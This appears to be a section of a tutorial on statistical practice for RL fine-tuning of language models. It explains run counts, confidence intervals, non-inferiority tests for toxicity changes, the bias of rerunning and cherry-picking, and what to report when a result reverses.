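Published formulas for the number of runs often contain an extra factor of 2 because they compare two recipes whose results both vary from seed to seed. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, uses one of these formulas. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each recipe, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99. The lab doesn't need the factor because it compares trained checkpoints with one fixed starting checkpoint, so only one side varies. Comparing the original notebook with a repaired one would need the factor, and detecting a 20% difference would take about 22 runs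 of each.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos made the same calculation after finding how much their Greek models varied between seeds. They needed about 11 runs per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They didn't have the resources for either. The seed experiment invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

Verma also warns that the standard deviation in the formula has to measure the spread between independent runs, not between prompts or between checkpoints from one run. A learner who instead used the 0.0336 that Fernando's notebook prints would conclude that the lab needs about 240 runs.

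A pilot study can supply the right figure, but a small one often underestimates it. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) worked through a case in which five pilot runs gave an estimate 40% too low, which would lead a researcher to plan 7 runs per algorithm when 17 were needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a final number above what the formula gives. Twenty pilot runs would take a lab learner more than five hours of training, so it is more realistic to plan for the pessimistic row of the table.

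The spread between runs on one test isn't a safe estimate of the spread on another. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), three runs of one reinforcement-learning method with different seeds scored between 68.4% and 83.2% on the ToolMind test, a standard deviation of 7.4 points. On four other tests, the same method and model had standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.1 points. The seeds changed only the order of the prompts and the texts sampled during training, and scoring used greedy decoding.

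### Intervals from a few runs

The 95% interval for the recipe effect is the average change plus or minus t × s ÷ √R, where s is the standard deviation of the runs' changes. If s is 0.007, the margins are:

| Runs | t | Margin | As a share of the starting mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 0.063 | 207% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.017 | 57% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.0087 | 29% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.0050 | 16% |
| 13 | 2.18 | 0.0042 | 14% |
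| 20 | 2.09 | 0.0033 | 11% |

Three runs can be enough when the effect is large. *DISCOVER* (2026) compares a method of choosing training examples for GRPO with random selection. With 10% of the data, the method scored higher than random selection in all three runs, by an average of 3.25 points. The standard deviation of the margins was only 0.45, so the interval ran from 2.12 to 4.37.

In the paper's original single run with 5% of the data, random selection did better than the method. With two more seeds, the method did better on average, 12.93 to 9.96, and the paper attributes the earlier reversal to seed noise. That explanation is reasonable, but the method's lead is also uncertain. The standard deviations were 2.29 and 1.35, and an unpaired interval for the difference, calculated from these figures, includes zero.

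Learners can also bootstrap the runs, using the same procedure as for two saved models but redrawing whole runs instead of dialogues.

With three runs, a 95% percentile bootstrap interval is much too narrow. The chance that a resample consists of the lowest run drawn three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, and the chance is the same for the highest run. Both exceed 2.5%, so the interval is the range from the lowest run to the highest. If the changes are distributed symmetrically, that range contains the true average only 75% of the time.

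Advice on the minimum number of runs varies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports good bootstrap intervals from about ten runs, based on tests that repeatedly drew small sets from 200 real runs. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs and prefer a t-test. The 2021 paper's number is probably lower because it redraws runs separately for each of many tasks and combines the results. The lab has one task, so the stricter advice fits it better.

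Even a t-test can show a significant difference between two groups of runs of the same program. Colas and colleagues compared two such groups, with five runs each, as if they were different algorithms and got a p-value of 0.031. The bootstrap also found a significant difference. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), ten runs of one algorithm, split into two groups of five, produced learning curves that seemed to come from different methods.

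The bootstrap can resample both dialogues and seeds when the conclusion is meant to apply to new ones of each. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) reports wider intervals from resampling both seeds and prompts than from resampling prompts alone. However, it used only three seeds, and resampling them can't show what result a fourth would have given.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean safe

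Suppose a recipe truly raises toxicity by 20% and a learner tests it with five runs. If τ is 0.007, the test has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant change. If it doesn't find one, the learner might wrongly conclude that the recipe is harmless.

Colas and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm that seemed to really differ. Five runs of each gave a p-value of 0.1, and they calculated a 51% chance of missing a difference of the size observed. With ten runs of each, the p-value was 0.0037.

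A non-inferiority test asks a more useful question, and medical researchers use it to check that a new treatment isn't unacceptably worse than an old one:

1. Before training, choose the largest worsening that would be acceptable. Call it M.
2. Run the planned number of seeds and calculate the 95% interval for the average change.
3. Conclude that the recipe is acceptable only if the whole interval lies below M.

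This test reverses the usual burden of proof. A small, noisy experiment makes the interval wide, so the recipe fails to pass, whereas in an ordinary test the same experiment would make it easy to find nothing wrong.

With 13 runs and a standard deviation of 0.007, the margin is 0.0042. If M is 20%, or 0.0061, the recipe passes unless toxicity rises by about 6% or more on average. With five runs, toxicity would have to fall by about 9% on average for the recipe to pass, and with three runs by about 37%.

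By the same calculation as before, a recipe with no true effect on toxicity has an 82% chance of passing with 13 runs. A recipe that truly makes toxicity 10% worse is only 10 percentage points from the limit, so it would need about 44 runs for an 80% chance of passing.

M depends on what the model is for, so it can't be calculated from the statistics alone. A learner may prefer to define it as an increase in the number of insults, which is easier to judge than a change in a classifier's average. Passing the test isn't enough to show that a detoxification recipe works, because that requires the entire interval to lie below zero.

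| 95% interval for the average change | Conclusion about the recipe |
|---|---|
| Entirely below zero | It lowers toxicity |
| Includes zero and ends below M | It causes no unacceptable worsening, but its benefit is unproven |
| Entirely above zero and ends below M | It raises toxicity by an acceptable amount |
| Entirely above zero and reaches M or beyond | It raises toxicity, perhaps unacceptably |
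| Includes zero and reaches M or beyond | Undecided |

### Rerunning until the result looks good

A learner who gets a bad result, as Ryan did on his second run after a first success, will naturally try again. With the notebook's eleven summaries, scoring noise and training variance together give the toxicity change from one run a standard deviation of about 0.0116. A recipe that truly raises toxicity by 20% would therefore still show an improvement in about 30% of runs, and five runs would have an 83% chance of showing at least one improvement.

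If the goal is to get a less toxic model rather than to judge the recipe, it makes sense to train ten checkpoints and keep the best, because some may really be better. But the winner's score exaggerates how good it is. When scored on eleven summaries, the best of ten would typically appear 0.0147 less toxic than the average, or 48% of the starting mean. About half of that would be a real difference and the rest luck. If the checkpoints don't truly differ, the winner would still appear 33% better, entirely by luck.

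The remedy is to rescore the winner on dialogues that weren't used to choose it. Verma describes a checkpoint that looked best on small tests of about 36 questions, where it scored 66.7% on one dataset. It scored 55.6% on 500 questions. Dufour and colleagues found that the winner can also depend on the test settings. When they tuned a generation setting for each model, 8 of their 25 seeds moved at least five places in the ranking.

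The best checkpoint's score isn't evidence about the recipe, even after a fair rescoring, because someone else who follows the recipe once should expect an ordinary checkpoint rather than the best of ten. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* criticises papers that select their top few runs.

Adding runs after looking at the results raises the false alarm rate, just as adding dialogues does. With five equally spaced tests, the rate is about 14% instead of 5%. There are two simple ways to avoid this:

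- Fix the number of runs in advance and test once, at the end.
- Allow one early test and divide the 5% between the two. For example, stop after seven runs only if the p-value is below 0.01. Otherwise complete all fourteen and require a p-value below 0.04.

The run that prompted the investigation should stay out of the average. It was singled out because its result was bad, so including it would bias the average towards a worsening. The learner should list the new seeds beforehand and report every run, as *DISCOVER* does. A run that crashes can be repeated with the same seed, but a run that finishes counts even if its score is disappointing.

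The plan should also specify the measure. Fernando's toxicity score and average reward supported opposite conclusions, so someone choosing between them afterwards could report either success or failure. Verma also found that the best of four ways of stabilising training depended on the measure, with one giving the highest accuracy at a fixed step and another reaching the highest training reward.

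### What to do when a result reverses

The following checks run from cheap to expensive. A learner needs the saved trained checkpoint for the second and third.

1. **Check for faults.** Make sure that dropout is off in both scorings, that the first KL value is close to zero, and that the notebook ran in order. If the two scorings treated the models differently, correct that before going on. If the fault is in the training, the worsening may be real for the notebook as written, but it says little about a repaired version.
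2. **Rescore the same two checkpoints.** Ten summaries of each of the original eleven dialogues take about eight minutes for both models. If the gap nearly disappears, the original result was mostly sampling noise.
3. **Compare the models in pairs on more dialogues.** Choose at least 160 at random and leave out the original eleven. This takes about twelve minutes and tests whether the checkpoint is more toxic in general.
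4. **Retrain with new seeds.** Thirteen or fourteen runs can detect a 20% change in the recipe's average effect. Each needs a new seed both at the top of the notebook and in PPOConfig.
5. **Read the most toxic outputs.** Take the highest-scoring texts from every model, including the starting one, and hide which model wrote them.

| Finding | What to call it |
|---|---|
| The gap shrinks on rescoring, and the paired interval lies below M | Noise |
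| The gap remains on the original eleven dialogues, but the paired interval on new ones lies below M | Noise from the choice of dialogues |
| The paired interval includes zero and reaches M | Undecided: score more dialogues |
| The checkpoint is clearly worse, but the interval for the new runs lies below M and includes zero or lies below it | One bad checkpoint |
| The interval for the new runs lies entirely above zero | A recipe regression, acceptable only if the interval ends below M |
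| The interval for the new runs includes zero and reaches M | Undecided about the recipe: carry out any further runs the plan allows |

Reading the outputs can change these verdicts. If the high scores come from harmless words, the model hasn't become more abusive, even though the classifier's average has risen. Conversely, *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can meet a limit on its average loss of safety and still get worse on a substantial share of safety prompts. Fraser and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their fine-tuned Mistral model's answers to requests for hate speech. The mean toxicity was fairly low, around 0.3, but some answers were highly toxic.

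One new insult doesn't establish a regression either, since the starting model might have written it if sampled again. To check, the learner can have the starting model and all the new checkpoints summarise that dialogue many times. If most of the checkpoints write insults more often than the starting model does, the recipe has made the model worse on that dialogue, regardless of the average.

The procedure stops early for Ryan's reversal. The order of the cells didn't cause it, but a fault shared by every copy of the notebook is still possible. Ryan closed the lab before thinking to try the first checkpoint on a toxic prompt, so that checkpoint was gone before the second run. Nothing in the post suggests that the second checkpoint was saved.

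The published numbers still allow a rough judgement. If the first run started from the average "before" score, its 19.94% improvement means toxicity fell by about 0.0061. In the second run it rose by 0.0172, so the two changes differ by 0.0233. With scoring noise alone, the standard deviation of this difference is 0.0130, and a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. Adding run-to-run variation with a τ of 0.007 raises that to about 15%. The change of sign is even less surprising, since two runs of a recipe with no effect have opposite signs half the time.

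Averaged together, the two runs give an estimated recipe effect of a 0.0055 rise in toxicity, with a 95% margin of error of 0.148, nearly five times the starting mean. Noise alone could explain the reversal, but the results don't settle whether the second checkpoint was worse or whether the recipe tends to raise toxicity.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to see what varied and what the uncertainty covers:

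- the number of runs started, the seeds, and any runs that failed or were left out, with the reason
- the change in mean toxicity for every run, in absolute terms as well as percentages
- the average change over runs, its 95% interval, and the method used to calculate it
- the standard deviation between runs, separately from the evaluation noise of one checkpoint
- the number of dialogues, how they were chosen, and the number of summaries of each
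- the value of M, the main measure and the rule for adding runs, and whether these were fixed before training
- the highest-scoring outputs, or a count of outputs that contain insults
- the software, hardware and settings needed to repeat the runs

The description of the interval should also state what stayed the same across runs. For example, *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that its standard deviations describe variation between training seeds on a fixed test, and are neither confidence intervals nor significance tests. For one method, it adds that all the runs began from the same partly trained model, so they don't cover variation in the whole training process. The lab's runs have the same limitation, because they all begin with the same downloaded adapter.

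If later runs overturn a published result, the correction should stay visible. Verma applied the book's own standards to earlier claims and withdrew a single-seed claim that a compressed number format caused no loss of quality. Another claim held up and a third became stronger. Verma recommends labelling a withdrawn claim and giving the reason instead of quietly deleting it. A learner could do the same on the course forum by adding the results of new runs to the original thread, including any that show an improvement.
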